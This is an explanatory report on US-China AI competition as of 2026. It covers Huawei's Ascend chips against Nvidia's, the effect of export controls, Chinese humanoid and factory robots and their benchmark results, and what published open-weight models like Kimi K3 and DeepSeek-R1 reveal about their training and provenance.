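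The 950DT may be no worse value than Nvidia's B300, the chip before Rubin, for work limited by memory bandwidth. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the 950DT and $40,000 for the B300, and at those prices the two offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar. But the 950DT does only about half as many calculations per second as the H100, a four-year-old design.

Huawei's next chip will narrow part of the gap. In September the company moved the launch of the Ascend 960DT up to the first quarter of 2027, according to dpa-AFX's *Huawei Moves Up Ascend 960DT AI Chip Launch To Q1 2027* (2026). ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) lists 288 GB of memory, which would match Rubin's, and 9.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth, which would be half of Rubin's. But Xu's plan for the 960 series only doubles the 950's computing speed, so Rubin would still compute almost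 nine times faster.

Huawei can't easily fix this with better design. American controls keep its manufacturer, SMIC, from getting the most advanced machines for printing circuits, and SMIC's best process fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the one used to make Rubin. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

### Whether volume can make up the difference

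China currently makes too few AI chips to make up for each one being weaker. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Adjusted for speed, Huawei's output is equivalent to about 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei would add less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia.

Only about 320,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million will be 950DTs. Outlook Business' *DeepSeek Bets On 160,000 Huawei Chips To Power AI Push*, relaying a Bloomberg report, puts 950DT output in the low hundreds of thousands and says that DeepSeek wants at least 160,000 of them for a data centre in Inner Mongolia. Filling the order could take more than a year, and the result would be one of the largest known clusters of Huawei chips. By the figures in the table, it would match about 9,100 Rubins in arithmetic or 33,000 in memory bandwidth. Nvidia is helping to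 build a single site in Japan with 27,500 Rubins.

The tightest bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million foreign stacks before an American ban took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out this year. If Huawei then had to rely on Chinese-made stacks, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if smugglers brought Huawei ten times as much memory in 2028 as all its Chinese suppliers combined, which is implausible, its output would rise to only about 11% of Nvidia's.

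By 2030, on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s a year. That would still be less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. These estimates leave out other Chinese chip designers and the chips that Google and Amazon make for themselves, and they cover new production rather than what each country's developers can already use. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites a study projecting that the United States will have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if Washington tightens its controls, much less than the ratio of about 25 between Nvidia and Huawei this year.

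Huawei's other answer is to wire more chips together. Xu announced a system of 8,192 950DTs that fills 160 cabinets and works as one machine, and he said it would have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's coming rack. By Nvidia's current figures, seven racks with 504 Rubins in total would match that computing power. Chips in different Nvidia racks exchange data much more slowly than chips in the same rack, so a large Huawei system could be better at some jobs. Huawei hasn't published the measurements that would show whether it is. SETN's *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市* (2026) reports that the 960 version will join 4,096 chips, down from a planned 15,488, and that experts blame the cut on shortages of memory and manufacturing capacity.

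### DeepSeek's work with Huawei

Developers need good software to use a chip's full speed. Nvidia has had years of feedback from the leading labs on its programming tools, CUDA, while Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is much less mature. DeepSeek ran into this problem in 2025. According to eWeek's *DeepSeek's AI Model Launch Delayed Due to Chip Struggles*, the company tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, with encouragement from the Chinese authorities. Huawei sent engineers to DeepSeek's offices, but they never completed a successful training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

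Running models on Huawei chips has gone much better. DeepSeek tuned V4, released in April 2026, for Huawei's hardware and gave Huawei early access that it didn't offer Nvidia or AMD. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) attributes much of the rush to buy Huawei's chips to that release. DeepSeek plans to use its 160,000 950DTs mainly to run models, though Huawei also designed the chip for training.

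Some Chinese companies do train on domestic chips. Meituan, best known for food delivery, said in June that it had trained a model on 50,000 of them. Epoch AI thinks this trend could reinforce itself, as a shortage of American chips pushes Chinese labs onto Huawei's, the labs find the faults, and Huawei fixes them. Chinese labs still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them.

### Talent, methods and energy

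Anthropic calls the Chinese labs' researchers world-class. This praise carries some weight because Anthropic competes with those labs and lobbies for tighter controls on them. A lack of talent probably isn't holding China back, though researchers with fewer chips can run fewer experiments.

The chip shortage also gives Chinese labs a reason to use less computing power. V3 uses a mixture-of-experts design, which saves computation by activating only a small part of the model for each token. Zhipu says a new design lets its GLM-5.4, with 750 billion weights, match models three or four times its size. If that holds up, it would greatly help a company short of chips.

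Better methods let labs do more with each chip, however, and they spread between countries. If DeepSeek halves the computing power that a model needs and publishes how, an American lab with ten times as many chips can use the same method and still have ten times as much effective computing power. Anthropic adds that labs discover such methods by running experiments, which also takes chips. Huawei's Xu credited DeepSeek with training models on far less computing power, but still expected AGI to need a massive amount of it.

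China has a clear advantage in electricity, which is plentiful and cheap there. This partly offsets the weakness of its chips. Huawei's current system of 384 chips draws nearly four times as much power as Nvidia's comparable one, but China can tolerate that because it has spare generating capacity. Until memory production grows, though, the supply of chips will limit China before electricity does.

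### Money and what Beijing wants

China's big technology companies have money to spend on AI. Orders from buyers including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent led Huawei to expect about $12 billion of AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. Specialist AI developers are financially weaker. Anthropic argues that Chinese labs lack the revenue and capital to pay for frontier computing, and that stock-market investors have begun to doubt whether the labs can make money from their models. Businesses also adopt Chinese open-weight models less than closed frontier models. Low prices attract users but leave developers less money to train their next model. A developer that has to pay more for chips, or loses a cheap source of training data, has less room to undercut its American rivals.

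The state has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, but its priorities don't always help developers reach the frontier. The clearest example is the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, which Beijing was holding back to make Chinese companies buy Chinese chips. An H200 does as many calculations per second as an H100 and has more and faster memory, so these chips were equivalent to about two-thirds of Huawei's output for 2026. The policy leaves Chinese developers with less computing power now in order to build a domestic industry that might free them from American decisions later.

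That choice fits the view of Chan and others that China cares more about the wide use of AI than about AGI. The government's "AI+" policy aims to put AI to work across the economy, and Huawei's chips are better suited to that than to a race to train the largest model. Even Anthropic, which considers model intelligence the most important part of the contest, warns that China could more than make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster and selling it more cheaply. But chips that are answering customers' questions can't be used for training, so wide use and model development compete for the same scarce supply.

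### Are the controls working?

Anthropic argues that export controls have been very effective and that Chinese labs have kept up through smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation. It notes that executives at leading Chinese labs name the shortage of computing power as a chief constraint. China's big investments in chipmaking also began before the controls, so the controls can't have caused all of them.

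Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in May that American policy had "already largely backfired" by giving up a market the size of China. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* also says that the controls forced Huawei to build its own supply chain. Both sides have money at stake, since Anthropic would gain from weaker Chinese rivals and Nvidia would gain from having Chinese customers.

Much of the disagreement is about timing. The controls have probably both slowed Chinese labs and sped up Chinese chipmaking, and their net effect depends on whether Huawei can replace the lost American chips faster than Nvidia improves its own. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that it can't before 2030. Huang would instead sell China older chips to keep it dependent, but when Washington tried this with the H200, Beijing kept most of them out. Beijing might have welcomed them if it hadn't already been through three years of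 bans.

The November rule is a better test than anything before it of whether Chinese labs kept up mainly by renting American chips or by using better methods. Losing the chips should slow them much more if they relied mainly on renting.

### The next year

Anthropic wrote in May that closing the loopholes and stopping distillation could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, compared with near parity if it did neither. On that view, China's lag should lengthen during 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* predicts that it will reach about nine months, mostly because of the defences against distillation. Those who think the controls have backfired have given no figure, but their argument implies that the lag will stay within this year's range of about four to eight months, or shrink as the 960DT arrives and more labs learn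 to use Huawei's software.

Slower releases would lengthen the lag even if each new Chinese model came out no further behind than before. Suppose a company's models are always five months behind when they come out. If it releases one every six months, it is 11 months behind just before the next release and eight months behind on average. If it releases one every 12 months, those figures become 17 and 11. Other Chinese companies would fill some of the gaps, unless their releases slowed too.

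The chip rule's effect won't show at once, because much of the training for models released in early 2027 will have run on chips rented before the rule. Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K4, could slip to the middle of the year, which makes it a useful test. If it matches the best American models of early 2027, the lag will be about the same as it was for Kimi K3. If it only matches Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, it will be a year behind. Even then, it would be hard to separate the effects of the chip rule and the defences against distillation, because both tightened in the same few months.

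## How fast China is advancing in robotics

Chinese factories now install more robots than the rest of the world combined, and a shortage of advanced chips does little to stop a country building them. That lead is in factory robots, which are mostly mechanical arms that weld, lift or assemble along paths an engineer has programmed. Many use little or no AI. Humanoid robots have arms, a torso and either legs or wheels, and makers have sold them in the thousands only since 2025. To do a job nobody has programmed step by step, a robot also needs an AI model to control it, and it's much harder to tell who is ahead in those models.

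### Factory robots

China installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, or 59% of the world total, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Installs 59 Percent of World's Industrial Robots* (2026). The United States came second with 38,500 and Japan third with 36,200, as Exame's *China lidera instalação de robôs industriais com 354 mil novas unidades* (2026) reports. Installations rose 20% in China and 12% in the United States but fell 19% in Japan.

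Chinese factories had 2,027,000 robots at work in 2024 (China Daily, 2025). China has 166 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers, compared with 1,220 in South Korea, 449 in Germany and 446 in Japan. The Robot Report's *U.S. robotics industry saw double-digit growth in 2025, says IFR* (2026) also puts the United States ahead of China on this measure. China's lead in the number of robots therefore comes more from the size of its manufacturing sector than from unusually automated factories.

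Chinese brands supplied 195,000 of the robots installed in China in 2025, or 55%. But Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports growth of 15% for domestic suppliers and 27% for foreign ones. Those rates imply that the domestic share fell from about 57% the year before.

### Counting humanoids

Chinese companies dominate humanoid robots far more than factory robots, but estimates of humanoid shipments vary widely. For the first half of 2026, WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) puts the world total at 19,100, citing the research firm Smart Analytics Global. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted over 22,000, and Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) reports that the research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000. The head of a Chinese industry group claimed more than 40,000 for China alone, but *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000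 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) notes that the group hadn't disclosed how it counted.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as a humanoid. AgiBot, the Shanghai company that tops most of the rankings, sells some models on wheels. Its Hangzhou rival Unitree says a robot on wheels isn't a humanoid, whatever its head and torso look like, according to El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026). Unitree makes mostly two-legged robots, so it would gain from the narrower definition.

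| Maker | Country | Shipped in 2025 | Shipped in first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | China | over 5,000 | 9,700 |
| Unitree | China | 5,511 | over 7,000 |
| UBTECH | China | 1,079 | about 1,000 |
| Figure, Agility, Tesla | United States | 150 to 500 each | not listed |

The 2025 figures for Unitree and UBTECH come from company filings, and UBTECH's covers only sales of full-size humanoids. The figures for AgiBot and the American makers are estimates by the research firm Omdia, reported in Fortune (2026) and CGTN (2026). The 2026 column comes from Counterpoint. Early estimates can be well off, and CGTN's January figure of 4,200 for Unitree was about a quarter too low. These uncertainties don't much affect China's lead. If Chinese makers had 97% of the 19,100 robots in Smart Analytics Global's count, makers elsewhere shipped fewer than 600 in total.

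Humanoid robot shipments have grown very fast. Counterpoint counted over 16,000 worldwide in the third quarter of 2026 (IT之家, *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台*, 2026), about as many as in all of 2025.

Tesla announced in October that it had started making its Optimus robot on high-volume lines in Fremont, California. Elon Musk wants to build 20,000 a week by the end of 2027, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026). At that rate, Tesla would need two and a half weeks to build about 50,000 robots, Counterpoint's forecast for worldwide shipments in 2026. Musk has a poor record on such targets. He promised 10,000 robots for 2025 but had several hundred by January 2026, according to International Business Times Australia's *Elon Musk Says Optimus Robots Will Ship to Customers in 2027* (2026).

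### Prices and customers

Smart Analytics Global expects sales of about 60,000 humanoids and revenue of $1.6 billion in 2026, figures also reported in TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026). That is about $27,000 each, already within the $20,000 to $30,000 range that Musk has given for Optimus at full scale. But this comparison favors the Chinese makers, because many of the robots they sell are small. UBTECH's full-size robots brought in about 820 million yuan in 2025, or 760,000 yuan (more than $100,000) each, including services.

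Most buyers don't put their humanoids to work in a factory. By Counterpoint's count for the first half of 2026, entertainment took 33.6% of shipments, data production and research 27%, guiding visitors 19%, manufacturing 12.8% and logistics 4.9%. Smart Analytics Global puts industrial and commercial uses at more than 70%. Both could be right if "commercial" includes entertainment, such as robots hired to dance at shop openings. Chinese customers account for over 85% of demand, so manufacturers have had to win over few buyers abroad.

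### How a robot learns to use its hands

Many of the newest robot control models are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. A VLA takes in camera images, a written instruction and the current position of the robot's joints, and produces a short burst of movement. It then takes in new images and produces the next burst.

Developers usually start from a model that has already learned from text and pictures, so it knows what a cup looks like but not how to lift one. People then steer a robot through tasks by remote control while a computer records the images, the joint positions and the operator's commands. During training the model sees the recorded images and predicts the movement. In the simplest version, the computer scores each prediction like this:

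loss = average of (predicted movement − demonstrated movement)²

If the operator turned a joint by 10 degrees and the model predicted 13, that joint adds the square of the error, 9, to the loss. A prediction of 11 would add only 1. As with a language model, the computer adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. If half the operators steer left around a bottle and half steer right, the prediction with the lowest loss is the average of the two, which goes straight into the bottle. Newer models avoid this by learning a range of possible movements. Training usually ends with more demonstrations of the particular job.

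Robot training data is scarce. People have been putting text on the internet for decades, but nobody was building a comparable archive of robots' joint movements and the matching camera footage. Recording an hour of demonstration takes an hour of a person's time and an hour on a working robot, and data from one kind of arm is less useful for another. When researchers increased the training data for one vision-language-action (VLA) model from 3,000 to 20,000 hours (a year's work for about ten people), its success rate kept rising with no sign of levelling off.

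Simulated practice and video are the main substitutes for data from real robots. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) describes how Alibaba's researchers turned first-person video of people using their hands into artificial data for two-armed robots. China has also begun producing real robot data in bulk. The Next Web's *A Chinese startup just dethroned Nvidia on the benchmark Nvidia helped build* reports that the authorities in cities such as Beijing and Shenzhen have set up state-backed "data factories", which helps to explain why so many humanoids go to data production. Nvidia's Jensen Huang calls data the hardest problem in robotics, and if he is right, China is spending its money on the right problem.

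### Chinese and American models on the same tests

The table compares models from the two countries on three shared tests.

| Test | What it covers | American model | Chinese model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboChallenge, best entries | 30 tasks on real robots | π0.5, 42.7% | Spirit v1.5, 50.3% |
| RoboChallenge, one model for every task | The same 30 tasks | π0.5, 17.7% | Qwen-RobotManip, 45% |
| RoboArena | Ratings for handling objects | Cosmos3-Nano-Policy, 1,881 | Spirit v1.6, 1,924 |
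| RoboLab | 120 simulated tasks | Cosmos3-Nano-Policy, 36.8% | none listed |

*RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) sets 30 tabletop tasks for ten robots of four types, which developers control over the internet. The tasks include placing objects precisely, using both arms and handling soft items such as towels. The researchers, most of them from the Chinese company Dexmal, tuned π0.5, a model from the American company Physical Intelligence, separately for each task. This gave a success rate of 42.7%. College volunteers prepared another version that used one set of weights for all 30 tasks.

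Spirit AI, a start-up in Hangzhou, took first place in January 2026 (China Daily, 2026). Alibaba's Qwen-RobotManip followed in June with 45% as a single general model. Both Chinese developers prepared their own entries, while someone other than Physical Intelligence prepared π0.5, so the margins probably overstate the difference.

China's lead on RoboArena is harder to attribute to home advantage, because Nvidia built the benchmark with Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley. Spirit v1.6 took first place in June, two days after Nvidia's own model did. If the ratings work like chess ratings, its 43-point lead means it would win about 56% of the time, which is close to even.

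*Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) reports late-October scores on RoboLab, which Nvidia runs. All four of the specialist robot models it lists are American. The researchers also trained Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.8-27B in simulation. The model solved 5.4% of the tasks before that training. Afterwards it beat the specialists on the 103 simple and moderate tasks, but it solved 13.2% of the 17 complex ones, against 25.3% for Nvidia's Cosmos3-Nano-Policy. So a general Chinese model that anyone can download is already a workable starting point for a robot's controller.

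Test results seem to depend a good deal on who runs the test. DreamZero, another Nvidia model, solved 25.7% of the tasks on RoboLab. On *X2Real* (2026), a simulated test by the developers of the Chinese Wall-OSS models, it solved under 5%, while their own unreleased model solved 54%. The tasks differ, so this doesn't prove bias, but a buyer shouldn't rely on either ranking alone.

Scores for a single model also vary widely with the test and its conditions. π0.5 solves 93% of the hardest set of tasks on LIBERO, an older simulated test, but only 56% when the simulated camera moves, according to *LIBERO-RIG* (2026). It solves 28% on RoboLab. On the real robots of *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test designed to be harder and more varied, it finished 17% of its attempts, according to *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026). Chinese models have the same weakness. LingBot, a Chinese model,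 had a published score of 95 successes out of 100 at handing over a block in simulation, but only 5 when *RoboSeed* (2026) repeated the test, though the conditions weren't identical.

In public tests, Chinese robot control models do at least as well as American ones, and in the spring and summer of 2026 they did slightly better. These tests don't cover the models that Tesla and Figure run in their own robots. The lead also doesn't mean much yet, because the best model fails at tabletop tasks about half the time.

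### Races, dances and factory trials

More than 100 teams entered the humanoid half marathon in Beijing in April 2026, and some of their robots ran faster than people do. According to IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026), only 38% of the teams used fully autonomous navigation, and the rest needed at least some human guidance. The winning robot, from the phone maker Honor, navigated autonomously. The race was a good test of motors, balance, cooling and batteries, which some teams could swap without shutting the robot down. It did not test whether the robots could use their hands, for example to pick up a box.

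Dances and martial arts routines are even weaker evidence that a robot can do useful work. Engineers train the robot in simulation to copy recorded human movements, so it performs a routine it has practised a very large number of times. Keeping its balance is a real achievement, but the routine determines what it does next. Unitree promoted its H2-X in October with a video of combat moves, and a company can film such a video as often as it likes and publish the best attempt.

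Remote control is also common when robots handle objects. A photograph in Global Times' *Unitree's post-IPO results show strong revenue growth* (2026) shows a student at a national robot contest in October using remote control to make a Unitree robot grasp something. RoboChallenge can't entirely rule this out even in a formal test. Yakefu and colleagues admit that because developers run the model on their own computers, a person could in theory be moving the arm. They also found that testers could deliberately get a good result by learning where to put the objects. They had seen the success rate for the same task and model swing between 0% and 100%.

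Factory trials are better evidence because somebody has a use for the result. UBTECH's Walker S robots have moved, sorted, assembled and inspected parts on trial production lines, and AgiBot has placed groups of its wheeled G2 robots with makers of electronics and car parts. But Counterpoint said in December that humanoids in manufacturing and logistics were still at the proof-of-concept stage, and it doesn't expect marked growth there before the first half of 2027. Accounts of these trials name the customers and tasks but omit the figures a factory manager would want first: how many parts the robot handles in an hour, how long it runs before it fails and how often a person has to step in.

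The most convincing case so far is Galbot, a Beijing company that runs robots in pharmacies with the delivery firm Meituan. Counterpoint says this has gone from a trial to everyday business. Pharmacies stay open for long hours and their stock keeps changing, so faults that a short demonstration would hide show up there.

### Better bodies or better brains

The case for Chinese leadership in robotics starts with the country's many component suppliers, which a Chinese expert credits with lowering costs and speeding up sales in an article on the Shanghai Stock Exchange's website (2026). Tesla's difficulties support his view. Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026) reports that Tesla calls Optimus the hardest product it has ever had to scale up, because no supply chain for humanoids existed. According to *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов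 Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026), Musk's list of unsolved problems includes the robot's hands and limits on rare-earth magnets from China. In June, Nvidia announced a standard humanoid design for other developers that uses a Unitree body, hands from a Singaporean company and Nvidia's own processor.

Having more robots could also lead to better AI, because they can record more data. This is how a surprise Chinese breakthrough might come. But the data's value depends on what the robots do. Entertainment is still their largest use, and a robot that repeats a dance in a theme park records very little that would help another robot stock a shelf.

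Some evidence suggests the United States leads in AI for robots. Nvidia's models placed second and third on RoboArena, behind Spirit, and did best on RoboLab's complex tasks. Chinese developers most often measure their models against π0.5, an American model. American companies also have more computing power for training. Tesla plans to invest over $25 billion in 2026, though this has to cover robotaxis, factories and much else, while Unitree spent 263 million yuan (about $37 million) on research in the first nine months of the year. But Chinese robotics firms raised $3.4 billion in venture capital in 2025, 42% more than American ones.

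China's lead in robot bodies, parts and prices is well supported, but an American lead in robot AI isn't, at least in models that outsiders can test. If the American lead exists, it must be in private systems. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, now thinks the breakthrough in robot AI is still one to three years away, according to 聯合新聞網's *上市後首份季報 宇樹科技第3季淨利潤年降17.3%* (2026); he had earlier said it might take ten. He has shares to sell, which gives him a reason to sound optimistic, but his company also more than tripled its research spending in the third quarter, mostly to pay for AI models, computing power and staff.

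### Too many robot makers

China has more than 140 humanoid robot manufacturers, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). In November 2025 the state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, warned of a market crowded with near-identical robots. In September 2026 financial regulators quietly slowed the companies' stock-market listings, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV as *China Slows Humanoid Robot IPO Rush As Hype Outruns Reality*. Unitree's shares had risen more than fivefold on their August debut, then fallen 55% from their peak.

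Regulators worry mainly about who the customers are. Local governments can put up 80% to 90% of the initial investment in data-collection centres and joint ventures, which then buy robots. One person close to investors told Reuters that some companies' valuations could fall by 60% to 70% without revenue from these centres. Venture capitalist Leo Wang called the boom "campaign-style innovation", a Chinese phrase for a rush into whatever the state favours. The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid IPOs after Unitree’s volatile debut* (2026) adds that new IPO applicants must show recurring revenue and either shrinking losses or real innovation. Unitree is one of the few companies that already make money, though The Standard's *Unitree's quarterly revenue surges 70pc in test for China's robotics sector* reports that its profit fell 17% in the third quarter.

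Public money therefore probably paid for some of the 27% of humanoids that went to data production and research, and shipments could drop if the subsidies stop. China needn't lose its lead if many humanoid makers then failed, because the companies that make the motors, joints and batteries would still supply the survivors. A shake-out would also show how many factories and shops would buy a humanoid at full price.

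## What can be learned from the models China publishes

Studying published models is the cheapest way to copy Chinese AI, and some Chinese companies help by publishing technical details and software. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 under its own licence on 27 July 2026, eleven days after it started selling access to the model. According to 凤凰网科技's *Kimi K3正式开源* (2026), the company also published a technical report on the model's design and training, and three pieces of the software behind it: a library for moving data between chips, a faster version of one of the model's main calculations, and a system for running the simulated computers on which the model practises tasks. A Western lab can learn a lot from this release, but not enough to reproduce Kimi K3.

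### What it costs to run one

On the Kimi website, Moonshot gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion weights. How much memory they take up depends on how precisely the operator stores each one:

size in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

Using fewer bits means rounding the numbers, which saves memory but can make the answers slightly worse. The table is based on chips with 288 GB of memory, such as Nvidia's B300, at $40,000 each, the price Epoch AI uses in its estimates.

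| Bits per weight | Size of the weights | Chips needed | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.4 TB | 5 | $200,000 |
| 8 | 2.8 TB | 10 | $400,000 |
| 16 | 5.6 TB | 20 | $800,000 |

These are minimums, because the chips also need working memory for every conversation in progress, and a single conversation with K3 can run to a million tokens. Nvidia sells the B300 in servers of eight, with 2.3 TB of memory in total. One server would fit the 4-bit version with about 900 GB to spare, and the 16-bit version would need three servers.

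Like DeepSeek's V3, K3 uses only a small fraction of its weights for each token. It has 896 blocks of weights, called experts, and uses 16 of them at a time. If nearly all the weights are in those blocks, K3 uses about 50 billion weights per token, not many more than V3's 37 billion.

A frontier lab can easily afford these sums, but they may not be worth paying for a smaller company. Alibaba charges $4.50 per million tokens of output for Qwen4-Max, a closed model of similar size, according to TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* (2026). The chips in one B300 server cost about $320,000, enough to buy about 70 billion tokens at that price. A company that needs far fewer tokens would do better to pay a cloud provider that already runs the open model.

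### Reading, adapting and studying it

An outsider can read much of a model's design without downloading the weights. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes how the usual file format begins with a short list of the name, shape and number format of every block of numbers in the file. The list shows how many layers the model has and how wide they are. Developers also publish the code that defines the order of the calculations, because nobody could use the weights without it.

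Moonshot says that K3 gets about 2.5 times as much out of its computing power as the earlier Kimi K2. It credits two changes to how information moves through the model, a larger pool of experts, and better "training and data recipes". An American lab can copy the design changes from what Moonshot published, but the recipes are mostly missing from the files, and Moonshot doesn't say how much of the gain they account for.

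Anyone with the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples. In February 2025, Perplexity, an American search company, released a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on subjects Chinese censors restrict. The owners of closed models allow some fine-tuning too, but they decide how much.

Researchers who run a model themselves can record the numbers inside it while it works, change them and see how its behavior changes. They can also test it as often as they like without the developer seeing their questions. This access is valuable for safety testing and for finding out what a rival's model can do.

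### What the files leave out

The weights don't include the training data, and the data from the first and longest stage of training is too large to fit in them. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which at roughly four bytes each is about 59 TB of text, some 85 times the size of the finished model. The sets of examples used in later stages are small. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* that a model with a trillion weights takes up about 2 TB, while the examples used to fine-tune it may take up less than 1 GB, so in principle a model could store all of them.

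The files also leave out the failed experiments and the rest of the training recipe. Some developers describe these in papers, but usually briefly. The supplement to DeepSeek's 2025 *Nature* paper on R1 is more than 70 pages long, and about one page covers unsuccessful attempts.

### Working backwards to the training data

Several groups have tried to recover the missing data. Morris and colleagues assume that the outsider has two sets of weights, from before and after fine-tuning. The difference between them is the total effect of the secret examples. The researchers then search public text for passages that would have pushed the weights in the same direction:

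match = (change the passage would cause) · (weights after − weights before)

The dot means multiplying the two changes weight by weight and adding the results. The method builds up a set of passages whose combined effect fits best, because the passages that match best individually tend to be near-copies of each other.

The test used GPT-2 medium, an old model with 355 million weights. The original fine-tuning set had 10,000 examples. The method instead picked 1,000 Wikipedia passages, labeled them with the fine-tuned model, and trained a new model on them.

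| Task | Random passages | Selected passages | Real training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting news stories into 4 types | 66% | 80% | 88% |
| Sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 types | 40% | 60% | 88% |
| Telling good film reviews from bad | 55% | 64% | 81% |

The selected passages closed between a third and two-thirds of the gap. They have a similar effect to the original data, but none of them need to have come from it.

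*WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) estimates only the mix of a fine-tuning set, such as how much of it was sports news and how much business. On a small language model called BERT, its estimate of each category's share was off by 4.6 percentage points on average. On the smallest GPT-2 it was off by 10.4 points, compared with 15.4 for guessing equal shares. The method also needs samples from the source that the developer drew on, which a Western lab studying Kimi wouldn't have.

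The best results came from getting a model to produce the data itself. A chat model's training text contains markers that show where the user's turn and the model's turn begin, and developers usually add them only in the later stages of training. Anyone running an open-weight model can give it only the marker that opens a user's turn. The model then writes a question, often very close to one from its training. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried this on OLMo 2 in *Extracting alignment data in open models*. OLMo 2's American developer publishes its training data, so they could check the output against the originals. A search for word-for-word copies would have missed at least nine in ten of the matches, because the model changed details such as the options in a multiple-choice question.

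They collected about 930,000 examples this way and trained a version of OLMo 2 with 7 billion weights on them instead of the original data. It scored 78% on school maths problems, against 74% with the original data, and 61% on a general knowledge test, the same as with the original data. It did worse on harder maths (17% against 21%) and much worse at following instructions (50% against 66%). They also drew 57,000 maths questions from a model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and used them to recover most of its performance on four maths tests.

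This leak is real and probably affects many Chinese open-weight models. But it yields only data from the later stages of training, and the copier still needs a base model to train on that data. Morris's and Huang's methods also need the original base model, so they fail if a developer publishes only the finished model. All three groups worked with models hundreds of times smaller than K3.

### Tracing where a model came from

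Weights are much better evidence of a model's ancestry. Each layer of a model has thousands of interchangeable units. Which unit does which job depends on the random numbers that training starts from, so two models that learn the same thing separately will have their units in different orders. Fine-tuning barely changes that order.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests whether two models are related by matching each unit in one to the most similar unit in the other, then checking whether the matched units are in the same positions. The test was run on all 210 possible pairs of 21 models and found all 69 related pairs. One of the models was made by training Meta's Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Llama 2 was originally trained on.

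Bin Adil and Aamir's tool needs only 100 to 300 MB of a 15 GB model. Tested on 15 published models with eight possible parents, it identified the right parent in all 13 cases where there was one, and produced no false matches. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) reports similar traces of origin in more than 110 pairs of open-weight models. A copier may try to hide the evidence by rearranging the weights in ways that don't affect the answers, but *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) reports a test that still works after this.

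The best-known dispute was between two Chinese companies. In July 2025 an anonymous group compared how much the weights vary from layer to layer in Huawei's Pangu Pro model and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The correlation was 0.927, while unrelated models usually score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied deriving its model from Qwen, and the analysis later disappeared from the web. Bin Adil and Aamir note that no neutral party was able to repeat the analysis.

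These tests don't show how the original developer made its model, so they are of little use to a copier, but they would probably expose a Western company that published a disguised Chinese model. If the company kept the weights private, investigators could examine only the model's answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes asking the suspect model and the original many varied questions and checking whether they agree more often than unrelated models do. None of the weight tests can detect distillation, because the student model starts from its own random weights.

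### What DeepSeek disclosed about R1

DeepSeek-R1 is the best test of how far publication helps, because DeepSeek published so much about it. The company released the weights in January 2025 with a preprint, *DeepSeek-R1*, that described the method. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave a fuller account in *Nature* that September.

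They started with V3's base model, which had learned to predict text but had no training as an assistant. They gave it questions with checkable answers, had it write several answers to each, and rewarded the correct ones. The training algorithm compares each answer with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes four answers and one is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the right answer an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The computer then adjusts the weights to make the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Nobody has to write a worked solution, and unlike an older method, the algorithm doesn't need a second large model to estimate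 how well an answer is going.

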